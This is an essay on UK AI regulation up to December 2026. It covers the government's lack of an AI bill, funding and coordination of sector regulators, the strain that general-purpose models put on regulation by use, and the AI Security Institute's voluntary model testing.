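As of early December 2026, the government has introduced neither the AI bill nor the duty, and the five principles remain guidance. A government spokesperson conceded in September that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

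The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less encouraging that autumn. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the second point overstated English law (Breese, 2026). A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also leaves out models that foreign companies build and British organisations use.

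In October, ministers proposed adding some powers over AI to another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health and energy. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause comes closer to the powers over developers that the Institute requested than anything in the 2022 policy paper, but letting ministers inspect companies would not oblige regulators to apply the principles.

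Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that he wanted an international agreement first. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the compact's aims as human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

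Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the cyber security bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government has set no timetable for a dedicated bill. Business Quarter also reported that the government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published on 20 November, emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators.

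The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since given another reason to hold back. He told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reported on 7 December in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

In 2023 the Institute had argued for the opposite order, because it thought international agreements were unlikely to prevent harm unless strong domestic rules gave companies a reason to change their behaviour. Reynolds's worry is serious for a law that puts demands on foreign developers, who could respond by keeping their models out of a fairly small market. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to have regard, which would apply only to British regulators and place no direct demands on those developers.

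## Central coordination, regulator funding and general-purpose models

A legal duty to consider the AI principles would not give a regulator the staff or information to apply them. Suppose a bank, a hospital and an exam board all build services on the same language model, which tends to misread text by people who learned English as a second language. The bank turns down some sound mortgage applications, the hospital sends some patients to the wrong clinic, and the exam board marks some good essays too low. Each organisation's regulator receives a few complaints, but none of the three can see that the complaints have the same cause.

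To find a fault in a language model, each regulator would need engineers who can test the model, and would have to compete with technology companies to hire them. If an exam board were using the faulty model, Ofqual could tell it to stop, but the fault would remain in every other product built on the model. Only the developer could repair it, and Ofqual would have no authority over the developer, which does not set exams.

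### Help from the centre

DCMS recognised part of this problem in 2022, when it noted that some regulators had much less AI expertise than others. It suggested that they might pool specialists or borrow them from industry and universities, but it put nobody in charge of this and attached no budget.

Some regulators already coordinated voluntarily through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its members, the ICO, the CMA, Ofcom and the FCA, regularly deal with technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in July 2023 that regulators whose work was less digital had small AI teams or none. Without their own AI funding, these regulators would benefit more than the forum's members from shared central staff.

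The March 2023 white paper went well beyond the 2022 policy paper. It proposed six central functions, each roughly corresponding to something Farmer and Parker had requested in 2021.

| Central function in the white paper | Nearest request in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Assess AI risks across the economy | Formal ways for regulators to share intelligence |
| Scan for new developments and find gaps in regulation | Attention to AI systems that fall between regulators |
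| Monitor how well the framework works | A central function to oversee statutory rules for AI |
| Support testbeds and sandboxes | Support for experiments |
| Educate businesses and the public | Support for public participation |
| Keep UK rules compatible with those abroad | Use of British influence over international standards |

The functions for assessing risks and finding gaps match the Institute's requests well. Others match less closely, because telling people about AI regulation does not involve them in it, and Farmer and Parker wanted international standards mainly to make AI systems easier to audit. The largest difference is that the Institute wanted a central function to oversee binding rules, while the white paper's team would monitor principles that regulators could ignore. Sanchez-Graells (2023) noted in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* that the Public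 Law Project and the Royal Statistical Society joined the Institute in criticising the plan's lack of ambition.

The Institute also worried about timing. The government expected to take a year or more to set up the central functions for assessing risks and spotting new developments, and until then it would rely largely on industry for information about AI. The Institute suggested that the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team, start small pilots at once. One would be a public record of harms and failures caused by AI. Others would develop tests for risky models and track demand for computing power, which gives some indication of how much AI companies are building. The central functions could later take over any pilots that worked.

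By February 2024 the government had set up a central team to assess AI risks, and it promised to set up a steering committee that spring to guide coordination between regulators. In PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* (2024), Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, said ministers should speed up regulation if companies defied regulators or a gap in powers emerged. He thought the central function would keep track of such problems.

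Clark's argument gives ministers a reasonable test for when to legislate, as long as they act on what the team finds. Coordination seems to have made little progress. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but that no single body coordinated their work.

### Money for regulators

In its 2023 request for funding, the Ada Lovelace Institute said that annual regulatory funding in civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail runs to tens of millions of pounds or more. It expected AI to need funding on a similar scale, whether one regulator did the work or many shared it. It wanted some of the money to go to the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for monitoring and enforcement, because their remits cover every sector.

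The comparison with nuclear regulation is only a rough guide to the right budget, because a nuclear regulator inspects a small number of dangerous sites, whereas AI regulators have to watch a very large number of products, most of them harmless. The Institute did not estimate how many staff or tests AI regulators would need.

In February 2024 ministers announced a £100 million package, including £10 million for regulators to build their AI skills. Nearly £90 million would go to nine university research hubs and a partnership with the United States on responsible AI. PoliticsHome described the whole £100 million as existing funding. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on the digital economy, called it "a drop in the ocean" and said that regulators still had "no teeth". Adam Leon Smith of BCS thought the government was right to fund and empower existing regulators.

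If 13 regulators had shared the £10 million equally, each would have received about £770,000. That could pay for a small team for a few years, but not for regular testing of the AI products in a whole sector.

The Ada Lovelace Institute responded the next day with a statement by Michael Birtwistle. He welcomed the extra money but said it fell well short of the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. The gap is real, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the £10 million added to the budgets of regulators that already had staff and premises, while the larger figure appears to cover the full cost of safety in several industries.

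Birtwistle also called the central risk function, the new AI Safety Institute and the work on standards for algorithmic transparency "promising first steps". His main complaint was that the approach was "all eyes, no hands", because the government could now watch for risks but had not given itself the powers or resources to prevent harm, or even to respond well afterwards. He warned ministers not to wait for companies to stop cooperating, or for a scandal like the Post Office's, in which faulty software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran local branches.

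Most of the large sums announced since then have funded more monitoring or defence against attacks. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the autumn 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing the most advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This added to £200 million from the previous Spending Review. Better tests may help regulators indirectly, but neither sum was for their own enforcement work.

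A smaller scheme, the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, supports new technology for private companies that check AI systems. The Institute supported such checks in 2023 but warned ministers not to overestimate what a young industry could catch. It suggested ways to create steady demand for good assessments, such as requiring some sectors to assess the impact of their algorithms.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted funding for civil society groups. Trade unions, consumer groups and local charities often hear about harms first, but many cannot afford to follow AI policy, and some that can are wholly or mostly funded by large companies. The Institute cited Open Banking, a scheme that lets customers share their bank data with other firms. The scheme had won praise for appointing civil society members to its expert groups, but criticism for not paying them to take part.

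Ministers have been more willing to spend on using AI than on regulating it, and in May 2026 the Institute questioned the evidence behind that spending. Its briefing *Measuring up* examined claims that AI makes the public sector more productive, but did not assess whether oversight of AI works. Markson (2026) reported in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that most of the studies the briefing reviewed measured savings in time or money and left out effects on service quality or staff wellbeing. Many also failed to account properly for a system's lifetime costs.

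Some of the methods were weak in ways that favour AI. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the Institute, described studies that asked workers how much time AI had saved them without letting them answer that a task had taken longer. In *Measuring up*, an article about the briefing, Parker (2026) reports that government estimates of the possible savings and productivity benefits run as high as £45 billion a year. Such estimates matter for regulation because the larger the expected saving, the more money any safeguard that slows adoption will seem to cost.

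Parker acknowledged the benefits. In the Institute's small study, social workers thought that AI transcription could make their work faster and better. But some managers suggested that they might use the saved time to give each social worker more cases, which could increase stress and drive staff away.

### Why general-purpose models strain regulation by use

DCMS's comparison of AI to electricity works less well for a general-purpose model, which the Institute calls a foundation model, because some of the danger can come from the model itself. When the Institute wrote in 2023, for example, Microsoft's search engine Bing used OpenAI's model GPT-4, so a regulator that examined Bing might trace a problem back to OpenAI.

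The Ada Lovelace Institute was also concerned that large developers could use their market power to push legal and financial risk onto the smaller businesses that buy their models. The Institute thought this would be especially bad for Britain, which is stronger in AI products and services than in the underlying models. It asked the government to clarify the law on liability so that the companies best placed to prevent a harm had a reason to do so.

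The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed in 2026, concluding that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, when those organisations often have less money and are less able to spot the risks.

Rules for developers would have to work alongside sector regulation, because a model's risks depend on how it is used. A model that occasionally invents facts is more dangerous in a hospital than in a recipe app, and its developer cannot foresee every product that others will make with it.

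The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, made a similar case in its 2022 submission to the call for views, *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”*. The centre agreed that regulating by context had many advantages, but its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, warned that AI was becoming more general-purpose and that regulation would struggle to keep up. She asked that the white paper consider how foundation models might strain the context-specific approach. She also expected harms that fitted no regulator's remit, such as those from using AI in scientific research with both peaceful and dangerous applications.

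Whittlestone recommended that a central government body monitor progress in AI and the inputs that drive it, and that officials explore formal methods for anticipating new developments. Regulators would also need training and outside experts. She did not insist on a single new institution, since several bodies might fill different gaps, but she wanted each to have a clear mandate and enough capacity.

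That autumn, the Institute proposed to MPs duties along the supply chain that would also have applied to companies that develop general-purpose models. The points MPs later cited from its evidence do not include Whittlestone's warning that such models might undermine the context-specific approach. On the available record, she made that argument to ministers first.

By July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, the Institute was making the argument in more detail. It wanted Parliament to set aside time for a law on foundation models. It also proposed that developers operating in the UK or selling to British organisations be required to tell the government when they began a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. They would also have to provide information such as internal audit results, supply chain details and access to their training data.

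The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted these rules to cover all powerful foundation models available in Britain. It objected to singling out "frontier" models, the most advanced at any given time, because the term is hard to define and its meaning keeps changing. Rules limited to frontier models could miss everyday harms, such as misread essays, caused by cheap models that are much less advanced.

### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

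The Institute accepted that reporting could begin with voluntary agreements or contracts, which would be quicker than a law. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety. Ministers built on these promises but did not add the legal requirements.

Ministers had given the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose purpose was to test advanced models for the government. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

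AISI gives the government much of the expertise that separate regulators lack. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, that it has more than 100 technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) reported in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities and that several other countries' safety institutes use its testing software, Inspect. Developers can fix a vulnerability before release without a legal order, so "all eyes, no hands" somewhat understates what voluntary testing can achieve.

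But AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer assume it would have privileged access, and suggested that it also help British testing companies become trusted suppliers.

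A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but an American developer under pressure from its own government might delay the British release. A legal power would be more useful if a developer wanted to sell in Britain but did not want AISI to test its model.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but stressed that it is not a regulator. AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, so companies do not have to give it new models before release or report incidents to it. If AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, nothing guarantees that anyone will act. The committee listed ten gaps in British oversight of AI, including the lack of powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a release.

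Ministers had shown little interest in turning the AI Security Institute (AISI) into a regulator. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This was essentially the 2022 policy paper's position, and it does not help a regulator deal with problems that originate in the underlying model.

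The proposed addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change this in some sectors. According to Smith, if an energy company relied on an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, require it to test the model, and penalise it for refusing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (2026) described the narrower aim of understanding how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stopping them from recurring. The effect will depend largely on the detailed regulations, which ministers have promised to write after consulting industry.

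Smith opposes the clause, partly because Britain depends on foreign models and regulation can delay them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The difference suggests that stricter rules may delay or prevent some releases, although Britain had delays without any AI law.

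Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026, when the Prime Minister's Office still described openness by AI companies as something the Prime Minister had asked for. Even if the bill passes, it would probably not help a student whose essay an AI model had misread, because the bill focuses on essential services.
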